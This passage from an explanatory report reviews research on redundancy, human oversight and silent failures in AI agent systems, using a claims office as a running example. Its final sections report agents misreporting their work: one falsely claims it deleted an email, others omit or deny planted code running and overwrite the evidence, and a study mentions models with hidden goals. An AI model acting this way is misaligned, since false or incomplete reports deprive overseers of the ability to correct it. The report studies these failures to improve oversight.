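The ranking can guide repairs. Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to the agent that REPA identified as weak. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average, while the system processed 16% more text. But they compared this with no retrieval at all, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent.

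### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Two often-quoted figures come from a study that planted no faults, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial research, web searches and software repairs. They report that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times.

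A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. The factor of 17 therefore cannot mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

The current version of the paper separates two measures. The *task-level* factor is the team's share of failed tasks divided by the single agent's share. The *trace-level* factor is an estimate of the extra computing caused by failed coordination between agents, based on the text they produce while working. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors. The table also lists average success rates, and the task-level column is calculated from these.

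| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| All-to-all | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Coordinator with side links | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher than most of these averages imply, but both estimates are far below 17.

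The trace-level factor is hard to interpret. The paper defines it in words, without a formula. Independent agents send one another no messages, and the paper records no coordination failures for them, yet their factor of 17.2 is by far the highest. They took only 58% more turns than a single agent, so the factor cannot mean that they did 17.2 times as much work. The factor also does not track success, since the all-to-all teams had nearly twice the coordinator teams' factor but solved slightly more tasks.

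In the paper's statistical model, the trace-level factor alone did not significantly predict performance once the other measures of coordination were included (p = 0.66). It had a significant effect in combination with the single agent's success rate. But each kind of team has one fixed value of the factor for all tasks, so the analysis cannot easily separate its effect from the effects of other differences between the kinds of team.

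The study supports the claim that a team can do worse than one agent when nobody compares its members' answers. Its independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without checking them or taking a vote, so neither factor applies to replicas with a voter. Kim and colleagues also gave every team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less to work with, which may explain part of the shortfall.

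Whether a team helped depended mostly on the task. A coordinator raised the success rate by 81% in financial research, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. It lowered the rate by 50% in a crafting game, where each step depends on the one before. Teams rarely helped when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), puts this threshold first, and its abstract omits the figures 17.2 and 4.4.

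### When more links help

More links between agents made teams more resilient in the ResMAS experiments, but they make an error harder to contain in the spreading model of Xie and colleagues. These findings can both be true because the same links carry corrections and errors.

Suppose two equally good agents judge the same claims, each is wrong on 10% of them, and their errors are independent. The first is right and the second wrong on 9% of claims, and the reverse is true on another 9%. The first agent then reads the second's answers. If, when they disagree, it switches from a right answer to a wrong one a third of the time and from a wrong answer to a right one two thirds of the time, it adds errors on 3% of claims and corrects errors on 6%. Its error rate falls from 10% to 7%. With the two fractions swapped, the rate rises to 13%. A link between equally good agents therefore helps only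 if the reader accepts corrections more readily than mistakes. This rule still holds if the agents share some errors, but the link matters less because they disagree less often.

Random chess answers are probably easy to resist, and agents without faults can supply better ones, so extra links should help. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, agents almost never dropped the false claim once they had adopted it, so links mostly spread the error. But the number of links did not alone determine the outcome, since the layered team with sideways links ended with lower coverage than the one without them.

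Links between agents can also create errors. In the study by Kim and colleagues, independent agents overlooked earlier information in 24.1% of cases, and a coordinator reduced this to 8.3%. But adding side links between the workers raised coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, from 1.8% to 12.4%.

A hub also stops whenever its coordinator does. Suppose each agent stops on 2% of days, independently of the others. A chain of five agents that needs all of them stops on 9.6% of days. A hub with four workers who can cover for one another stops on only about 2%, nearly always because of the coordinator. A standby coordinator that always took over correctly would reduce this to 0.04%. The standby would not help if the coordinator gave wrong instructions, because the workers have been told to follow them. The hierarchical systems looked robust in Huang and colleagues'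 comparison partly because the faults were in the workers.

### What planted faults leave out

Most of these experiments plant faults in one agent, or in several independently, and leave the rest working correctly. If a shared cause, such as the bold price on the garages' invoices, misled every agent, none would be left to correct the mistake.

The planted faults are also unusually persistent. By default, Huang and colleagues' program corrupted every message the faulty agent sent. A real agent might fail on 3% of invoices and handle the rest correctly, which does less damage per day but gives the rest of the team fewer chances to notice. This research hardly covers agents that respond slowly or give conflicting information to different teammates, although both faults occur in ordinary computer systems.

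Stronger models may not make a team safer in such tests. When Huang and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions, the average drop was 11.4% with GPT-3.5 but 18.2% with GPT-4o, because the newer model was better at following the instruction to make subtle errors. The larger drop is partly an effect of the method, since a real faulty agent has no such instruction. GPT-4o is now old, and many of the other results come from small models, so the exact figures may not apply to the agents companies use today.

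Most of the studies measure the team's final score, not whether anyone learned that an agent had failed. A team can keep its score while losing its spare agents one by one. The tasks are also short, no person works in the team, and wrong answers do not trigger real actions such as payments. Failures that nobody planted may therefore look quite different.

The claims office could run a more realistic test on copies of past claims. It could plant the bold-price mistake in all ten extraction agents at once, leave the reviewers and the other checks as they are on a working day, and measure how long somebody takes to notice.

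## Experiments and trials: people and machines checking each other

The teams in the planted-fault experiments included no people, but many organisations rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. That person is a backup only if they notice errors the machine misses. People may put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. They may also see the machine's answer before they check it, and find it plausible.

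### Two people watching one machine

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants did several tasks at once. One task was to monitor an automated system and cross-check its decisions, either alone or with a partner. Participants who had a partner and expected only the pair's joint result to count made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the system's failures. Together, the two partners did no better than one person working alone.

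Whether a loss of 25% cancels the benefit of a second person depends on how well one person does alone. Suppose someone working alone finds a share p of the failures, and each partner in a pair finds 0.75p. If the partners miss failures independently, the pair finds 1 − (1 − 0.75p)². This is more than p only if p is below 89%, and above that point, sharing the check does more harm as p rises. If a lone person finds 60%, the pair finds 70%, but if a lone person finds 95%, the pair finds only 92%.

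Other pairs, who expected feedback on their individual performance, checked about as carefully as people working alone, and together they found more failures than one person did. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that participants with a partner checked less unless they expected individual feedback. These results suggest recording each reviewer's catches at the claims office, as well as the team's.

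The evidence that people check automation less when they have a partner is stronger than the evidence that a pair does no better than one person. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, reports an experiment in which 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the automation's 144 decisions, and people with a partner each checked 85. Pairs together checked 125, counting every decision that at least one partner checked. The difference between pairs and people working alone was not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when working with others, cancelled the whole benefit of a second person. But the pairs' total was over 11% higher, and an experiment with so few pairs can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.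 The automation also never failed, so the experiment measured how many decisions people checked, not how many failures they caught.

### A person checking after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the human partner with a robot. They analysed data from 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small window that the students moved with the mouse, so the computer could record where they looked and for how long.

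One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot arm seemed to have inspected, with red marks around the defects. The robot only imitated an inspection, and the experimenters had placed the marks in advance. The marks were perfect on the first 240 boards, which contained 72 defects. On the last 80 boards, 5 of the 24 defects had no mark.

Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, while students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, spent about the same time on it, and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a manager could not detect the problem by measuring time per item.

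This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers had predicted that students with the robot would search less of each board and spend less time on it, and neither happened. The difference in detection is based on five defects per student. The paper reports a p-value of 0.029, but this appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. The test statistic (Z = −1.83) corresponds to about 0.07 in a two-sided test, above the usual limit of 0.05. The groups may also have differed from the start, because students had signed up either for a study advertised as human–robot collaboration or for one on visual inspection.

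*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes another possible explanation besides loafing, the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people who rarely find a target become more likely to miss the next one. The students with the robot had looked at 240 boards with no unmarked defects to find, while those working alone had been finding defects throughout. Because a reliable machine rarely makes errors, it could produce this effect even in people who feel fully responsible for the work.

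The students were still a useful backup, catching about two thirds of the defects the robot missed. The robot's marks alone missed 5 of the 96 defects, or 5.2%. Students checking after the robot missed 1.7 of those five on average, so together they missed about 1.8% of all defects, provided that the students left the correct marks in place. Students working alone missed about 20%. If the students with the robot had caught unmarked defects as often as those working alone, the combined figure would have been 0.8%, so the lapse in attention roughly doubled the number of defects that got past both.

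### Checking with or without the first answer

A check is *independent* if the second checker does not know the first one's answer, and *primed* if the second checker knows some or all of it. Cymek's 2024 paper tests both kinds with simulated mammograms (breast X-rays) in which participants searched for a hidden letter E.

Sixty people took part in the experiment with independent checks. Those who believed they were half of a pair searched as long and as thoroughly as those working alone. A person working alone found 40% of the targets, and two partners' combined results covered 71%. If the partners' misses had been independent, their individual detection rates would have given a combined 73%. People who worked apart therefore came close to this ideal, while Knight and Leveson's separately written programs fell well short of it. The pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 in 320 images compared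 with 1.6 for one person.

In the experiment with primed checks, which had 57 participants, second checkers saw marks that they believed came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first 240 images and then stopped, although the last 80 images contained nine targets. Second checkers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first checkers and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second checkers was statistically significant. Second checkers found an average of 3.1 of the nine unmarked targets, about the same as people working alone (3.2). Priming did not measurably reduce detection, though a moderate reduction could have gone undetected with this number of participants.

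Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews did find a loss. When participants did three tasks at once, second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings cut their effort substantially, but those who did not see the ratings kept it up. In a document-checking experiment, people spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable first reader, but not when they followed a less reliable one. Loafing may therefore depend on how busy the checker is and how good the first answers have been, so a busy reviewer who checks an accurate AI agent may be more prone to it.

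Independent checks are hard to maintain in real workplaces. At a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, observers followed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses independently, so the nurses were not to tell each other the details beforehand. Observers saw an independent check for only 36 of these doses, or 1%. For 92.5%, one nurse told the other something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none.

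The required checks made no detectable difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the plausible range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. The range is wide partly because only 231 doses went without a full check. The result therefore does not rule out a moderate benefit from primed checks, and 36 doses are far too few to judge independent checks.

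A double check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do one for 416. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses' choices may explain part of this difference, because they were more likely to ask for a check if they had little experience or were not multitasking. A nurse who asks for a check because something looks odd probably also gets a more attentive one than a nurse who only needs a signature.

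Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Across the hospital, this added up to about 133 hours of nurses' time a day and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Most of the 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses who worked through a simulated case missed its planted errors, but 7 of the 21 pairs told to double-check found them, compared with 2 of the 22 told to single-check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that found only three studies of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether nurses did the checks. The paper's own review of 14 studies attributes skipped checks to interruptions, time pressure, having no colleague free and a belief that the risk was low.

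A check can also be recorded as done when staff did only a small part of it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving strong painkillers, staff did a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% of them did.

If reviewers at the claims office see the agent's figure beside the invoice, their checks are primed. The software could make a check independent by hiding the figure until the reviewer has typed in the amount due. This would take longer, so the office might do it only for a random sample of claims and for the largest payments.

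### Replacing one of two radiologists

Breast screening is a large test of whether a machine can take over part of a human backup's job. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to keep this up because they have too few experienced radiologists.

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The program also supported the radiologists' decisions, so their reading was not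 independent of it.

In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with standard reading, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052), so at that stage the trial showed only that detection had not declined. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

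Later results were more favourable. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. With two readings per examination, 100 examinations need 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112, which suggests that about one examination in eight still went to a second radiologist.

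Finding more cancers does not prove that screening has become safer, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. *Interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better measure of what screening missed. Many of them are silent failures, because the woman received a normal result at screening. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to test for *non-inferiority*, and it showed that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher with AI support, and specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

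MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with AI support, plus a second radiologist for the riskiest examinations, can match two radiologists. It doesn't show that the second radiologist had been useless. The AI group used the program on every examination but had no second radiologist on most of them, so the trial cannot separate the effect of adding the program from the effect of removing a reader. It also doesn't show that the remaining radiologist is unnecessary, because a radiologist still read every examination.

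The arrangement also makes two safeguards depend on one score. If the program gives a cancer a low score, no second radiologist reads the image, and the score may reassure the first. *Performance across different versions* analysed past mammograms and found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under the MASAI rule, the other 12.9% would have had only one reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, so an update can halve the number of such cases. An update could also increase the number, so a clinic would need to test each update on old images before installing it. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, some of which may not have been visible at the time of screening.

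Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and used AI as an independent third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. Any examination the AI rated above a set risk went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than the usual two. This design saves no reading time, but a low AI score cannot remove or influence a human reader.

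### Doctors and language models that make different mistakes

Diverse redundancy can also combine people with machines. Zöller, Berger and colleagues tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), using 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform for doctors. Physicians had given 40,762 answers, each listing one or more possible diagnoses. Five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, listed their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

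A program translated all the answers into standard medical terms so that synonyms counted as the same diagnosis. It then gave each diagnosis 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied the points by a weight for the accuracy of whoever wrote the list, and added them up across lists. Suppose a doctor ranks gout first, one model ranks an infected joint first and another ranks rheumatoid arthritis first, but all three rank Lyme disease second. With equal weights, Lyme disease wins with 1.5 points, against 1 for each of the others. The method can find the right answer even if nobody ranked it first, as long as the wrong answers differ from list to list.

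Mixed groups did better than doctors alone or models alone. Adding a doctor improved every model's results, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. Replacing one member of a group of doctors with either of the two best models also improved the group's results. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, usually improved a group slightly.

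Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to doctors and models making different errors. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual doctor had listed it, most often in first place. When both were wrong, a doctor and a model were also less likely than two models to put the same wrong diagnosis first.

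In their data, the errors were only partly independent. An individual doctor listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed. These rates would have been the same if doctors' and models' errors had been unrelated. Some cases are hard for both, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory of separately written programs would predict. A doctor is still a more diverse backup for a language model than another language model is.

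The doctors and models in this study answered separately, and a program combined their answers using weights learned from cases with known solutions. Zöller and colleagues think the improvement is probably an upper bound for real clinics, because the platform's editors may have left out the most routine and the rarest cases. The models are now old, and a doctor added the least to the best of them, so a doctor may add less to a current model.

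### When the person decides what to do with the advice

A person usually sees the AI's answer and decides whether to follow it. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice. Trials with doctors suggest that the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, can be just as harmful.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual reference sources, a difference that chance could explain. Physicians gained little from access to the model, even though it scored 16 percentage points higher on its own than the physicians without it.

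A more structured way of working gave better results in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each made an independent assessment, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Those with traditional resources scored 75%.

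The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than the clinicians who worked with it. The AI was a good backup for the clinicians, but the trial found no evidence that adding a clinician made the AI more accurate.

Average scores don't show whether a person is a good backup for a machine. A clinician who accepted every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time would also score 90%, but would catch none of its errors. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 cases and the clinician working with it is right on 85. The clinician might have corrected none of the ten errors and spoiled five right answers, or corrected eight and spoiled 13. In the second case, the clinician is a much better safeguard against the AI's errors but also spoils more of its right answers. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter has to count corrected errors and spoiled answers separately, or plant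 wrong advice, as Cymek and colleagues did when they left defects unmarked.

Research on automation suggests that people catch fewer of a machine's errors when it is usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews studies of *complacency*, in which an operator monitors a machine too little and so misses its failures. Complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, and it affects experts as well as novices. In one study, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

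This complicates the case for better AI agents but doesn't overturn it. Suppose the office's extraction agents improve from 10% wrong claims to 2%, and reviewers catch 50% of errors instead of 80% as a result. The errors that get past both still fall from 2% to 1% of claims, but that is only a twofold gain from a fivefold improvement in the agents. If the invoices then change and the agents' error rate returns to 10%, reviewers who still catch only half the errors will let through errors in 5% of claims, compared with 2% before the improvement.

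### Too few errors and too many alarms

An alarm can direct a person's attention to the rare cases that need it, but only if the person responds. *Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond less after many false alarms. The resulting harm can be much greater than the alarm's own error rate would imply.

Suppose the people who handle the office's alarms match the share they investigate to the share they expect to be real, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. When 400 claims a day are wrong, 43% of the alarms from the check described earlier are real. If people investigate 43% of the alarms and cannot tell in advance which are real, they deal with about 155 of the 360 wrong claims the check caught. When only 50 claims a day are wrong, 8% of alarms are real, and they deal with about 4 of the 45 caught. The check flags 90% of wrong claims in both cases, but it has almost no effect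 in the second.

Breast screening also has many false alarms. In MASAI's interim analysis, 22 of every 1,000 women in the AI group were recalled for further tests. About six of those 22 had cancer, so almost three quarters of the alarms were false. But a recall routinely leads to further tests, whether or not a member of staff believes that particular alarm. The office could similarly hold every flagged payment until somebody has recorded a decision, although it would then need enough staff to keep the queue short.

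Cymek describes how airport X-ray machines insert fake images of threats into scans of passengers' bags to keep screeners attentive when real threats are rare. The office can already use planted claims to test its reviewers, and these could also help keep them attentive.

The office with 50 wrong claims a day could plant another 100. Its check would flag about 90 of them, and the share of alarms that point to a mistake would rise from 8% to 21%. If people again matched their response rate to that share, they would deal with about ten of the day's 45 genuine mistakes instead of four. At five minutes per alarm, the planted claims would take seven and a half hours of staff time a day, nearly a full day's work for one person. Telling each person how many planted mistakes they caught would also give them the kind of individual feedback that kept partners from loafing in Cymek's experiments. The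 software would have to remove the planted claims before the office paid out any money.

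## Records and tests of whether AI agents report their own failures

People miss many of a machine's mistakes, so it would help if the machine reported them itself. An AI agent can explain in plain language what went wrong, which ordinary software rarely does. But it can just as easily write a convincing account of work it did badly or never did.

Most research on how agents fail starts from visible failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known catalogue of them, based on more than 1,600 labelled *traces* (step-by-step logs of what agents wrote and did) from seven agent frameworks. It sorts the failures into 14 kinds in three groups: badly specified tasks, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. The labellers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete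 agreement). Wu (2026), who summarises the catalogue in *When Errors Become Narratives*, points out that its traces come from benchmark tasks, where a failure usually shows up as a wrong answer or an unfinished task. A claims office has no list of correct answers to check its work against, so it needs a record of failures that nobody noticed at the time.

### Silent failures in one assistant system

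Wu kept such a record for a personal assistant that has run continuously on one Mac since March 2026. The assistant collects notes, writes daily digests and sends them to its owner by chat message. It has about 40 scheduled jobs and can use models from eight providers. By June, it had 4,286 unit tests (automatic tests of small pieces of the program) and 827 other checks. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic indicator looked normal.

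| Class of silent failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer behaves differently from the one used for development | 1 | A text tool on the Mac rejected a malformed character, which stopped a monitoring script for seven days |
| The design rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a settings file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software swallows an error or strips out its cause | 5 | A failed digest produced only the alert "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
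| A model turns an error into false content | 4 | A digest reported an industry crisis that had not happened |
| Someone omits a step, or a diagnostic tool is itself blocked | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

The "Bad Gateway" alert hid the failure of a backup model provider. The main provider had stopped working, a circuit breaker had cut it off, and the daytime jobs had then used up the backup's free quota. The backup's error message identified the exhausted quota as the cause, but three programs relayed the message in turn, each passing on less of it. The owner received an alert two days in a row and could do nothing useful with it.

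The 60-day failure lasted so long partly because the diagnostic tools were failing too. The Mac security rules that blocked the backup job from the disk also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned nothing, which the system recorded as "normal". Wu has since made them report "access denied" separately from an empty result.

People found about 70% of the failures by noticing something wrong with the assistant's output, such as a digest that looked shallow or had not arrived. Unit tests found almost none, largely because Wu selected silent failures, and a failure caught by a test would not have been silent. The record therefore cannot show how many failures the 4,286 tests prevented.

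### An error message that became news

Systems without language models can also have most of these failures, including the *gray failures* described earlier. Wu considers the false content new and calls it "fail-plausible".

In one case, a nightly job searched for themes across about 290 notes. It asked a model to extract the interesting points, then asked a model to find connections between them. A malformed character in one piece of text cut a request short, and the server rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". A logging function printed this message to the same output channel as the extracted points, and the next program saved everything on that channel, including the error message, as findings.

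The second model call therefore received error messages instead of findings. It had instructions to find a theme, and it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data). The system sent this to the owner as a routine digest. All the tests still passed, and no alarm went off.

The most important fix was a single script operator that sends diagnostic messages to a separate channel. Wu regards the failure as a fault in the system around the model, because the model had done what models usually do with odd input. The claims office could have the same problem. If the scanning program returned "Error 400" instead of an invoice, an extraction agent might record a £400 repair.

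In another incident, the assistant treated a system alert about a failure as an ordinary message and saved it in its chat history. Thirty-six minutes later, the owner asked an unrelated question, and the alert, which was not meant for the model, caused it to answer with invented instructions for changing the Mac's security settings.

### Alarms tested by sabotage

Wu now tests each new alarm by deliberately causing the problem it should detect, confirming that it goes off, and undoing the damage. This is fault injection applied to the alarms instead of the nodes. During one such test, a new check passed when it should have failed, because 67 checks had their code stored under the wrong field name. For months, the system had been running empty instructions for those checks and counting them as passes.

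Wu also staged 16 failures in the working system, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The alarms caught all 16, but only after Wu added more alarms in response to early results.

The system also removes error messages and alerts from the chat history before a model reads it, and labels each source by how trustworthy it is. Instructions to the models forbid specific fabrications from past incidents. In one job, the targeted kinds of unsupported claim fell by between 53% and 92% after these changes. An alarm about the message gateway now bypasses the gateway.

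Repairing a fault in one place did not stop it from returning. Wu fixed a missing line in one script, and two days later an automatic editing tool introduced the same fault into eight others. For some types of fault, Wu wrote a program to search the whole system. None of these types had recurred by the end of the study, although some of the programs had been running for only a few weeks.

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of them if they happened again. The first result is weak evidence about the earlier checks, because an incident was recorded only if those checks had missed it. The second is more informative, but it concerns repeats of known failures.

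The study covers one system, and its only author owns and runs that system. Anthropic's model Claude helped build the defences, wrote the incident reports with Wu and drafted the paper. No independent reviewer classified the incidents. An owner who reads every digest closely may notice more failures than a busy office would, and the study leaves out any failure that was still undetected in June.

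### Code that passes its tests

A larger sample comes from agents that repair software. Bai, Waseem and colleagues gave each of seven agent frameworks 150 security-related programming tasks (*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, 2026). All seven ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Four divide the work among agents with different roles, and three use a single agent. Of the 1,050 runs, 1,030 produced usable results.

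Bai and colleagues looked for code that ran and passed the available tests but was insecure. Automatic security checks flagged 252 possible cases, and manual review confirmed 170. In 39 of the confirmed cases, the agent had attempted a relevant defence that did not fully work. The 170 cases are about one in six runs, but this is not an estimate of how often such agents fail in practice, because the researchers chose later tasks partly to find more examples of particular failures and did not manually review code that the automatic checks had passed.

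In 82 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task required. In one of them, a program passed text from outside straight to the computer's command line. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous instruction. The tests passed because they used only harmless text. In another 36 cases, the agent added a defence that an attacker could get around, and in 52 it introduced a new weakness.

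Multi-agent systems produced 115 of the 170 failures, or about 19 per 100 runs, compared with about 12 per 100 for single agents. Newly introduced weaknesses account for more than half of this difference. Two of the multi-agent frameworks write extra files, such as configuration templates, and some of the weaknesses were in those files.

About three quarters of the 115 failures began in planning or design, before any agent wrote code. For example, one task called for a program that opens files at a user's request. The planning agent divided the job into reading the file and formatting the reply, but did not mention that users must be restricted to one safe folder. The programming agent followed the plan. The reviewing agent checked the program against the plan and approved it.

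Reviewing agents rarely flagged the problem in the 170 confirmed cases, so a reviewer's approval is weak evidence of security when the reviewer works from the same incomplete plan. The cases can't be used to measure how good the agents are at reviewing, because a weakness that a reviewer caught and had repaired would not be among them. Bai and colleagues suggest checking for security during planning and design as well as at the end.

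Using a different framework often did not help either. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness, and these cases make up 107 of the 170. The shared model could explain this, but the frameworks also received the same task descriptions, and the study cannot separate the two causes.

### Reports that contradict the records

The coding agents passed the tests they had, but an agent can also report that it has finished a task when the system's records show that it hasn't. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes examples from a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts, permanent storage and wide control over their computers.

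A researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent owned by someone else, then asked the agent to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After some discussion, it erased the email setup on its own computer, which cut off its access to email, and reported that it had reset the account and deleted the secret. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

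Another agent listed six emails when a researcher asked for everything from the past 12 hours. When asked to cross-check, it listed 18 conversations, the complete set. A follow-up question exposed this omission, but the deleted-email claim came to light only because the owner looked at a record outside the agent's control. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, so their examples don't show how often they do.

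*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) reports how often an agent disclosed a problem in one narrow situation. The experimenters put a file in the agent's workspace that could cause the computer to run planted code while the agent did an ordinary task. The code ran in 62 trials, and independent logs recorded it. The agent's final report mentioned the problem in 13 of those trials (21%). In three of those 13 reports, the agent denied that the code had run, although the logs recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times.

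Some agents noted the problem in their trace while working but left it out of the final report, so a person who read only the report would have missed it. Inspecting the workspace afterwards was also unreliable, because agents sometimes deleted or overwrote the file that the planted code had left. In one trial, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna overwrote it with a summary of its task. The claims office would therefore need a log that its agents cannot edit, and something other than the agents' own summaries to compare it with.

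### Training a model to admit failure

Developers can also try to train models to give better reports. In 2025, OpenAI published a method called *confessions*. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model answers and then writes a separate confession about what it did. Training rewards the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the model did the task, so admitting a shortcut does not reduce the reward for the answer. The method missed only a small share of misbehaviour. In related work, models that had learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to admit to hidden goals.

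OpenAI's method trains the same model that does the work, so it could in theory make the work worse. *Split Personality Training* instead trains honest reporting into a small set of added weights, which are switched off while the model does its main task.

Whether a model keeps admitting its failures may depend on chance if training doesn't reward honest reports. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. The model started with a habit of admitting failed attempts, but the training rewarded only correct solutions. They repeated the training 20 times with different random choices.

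The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles. But when they failed, one admitted it 90% of the time and another only 26%. Very small changes can cause such differences. In one test, Feng and colleagues saved the model halfway through training and resumed from that point ten times. The ten versions admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures, the widest spread in eight such tests. Even splitting the same calculations into different batches, which changes only how the computer rounds numbers, produced large differences.

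Suppose the claims office tests two versions of an agent that each get 400 claims a day wrong. If one reports 90% of its errors and the other 26%, the first leaves 40 errors a day unreported and the second 296. Both versions would score the same on an accuracy test, so the office would have to separately measure how often the agent reports its errors each time the vendor retrains the model.

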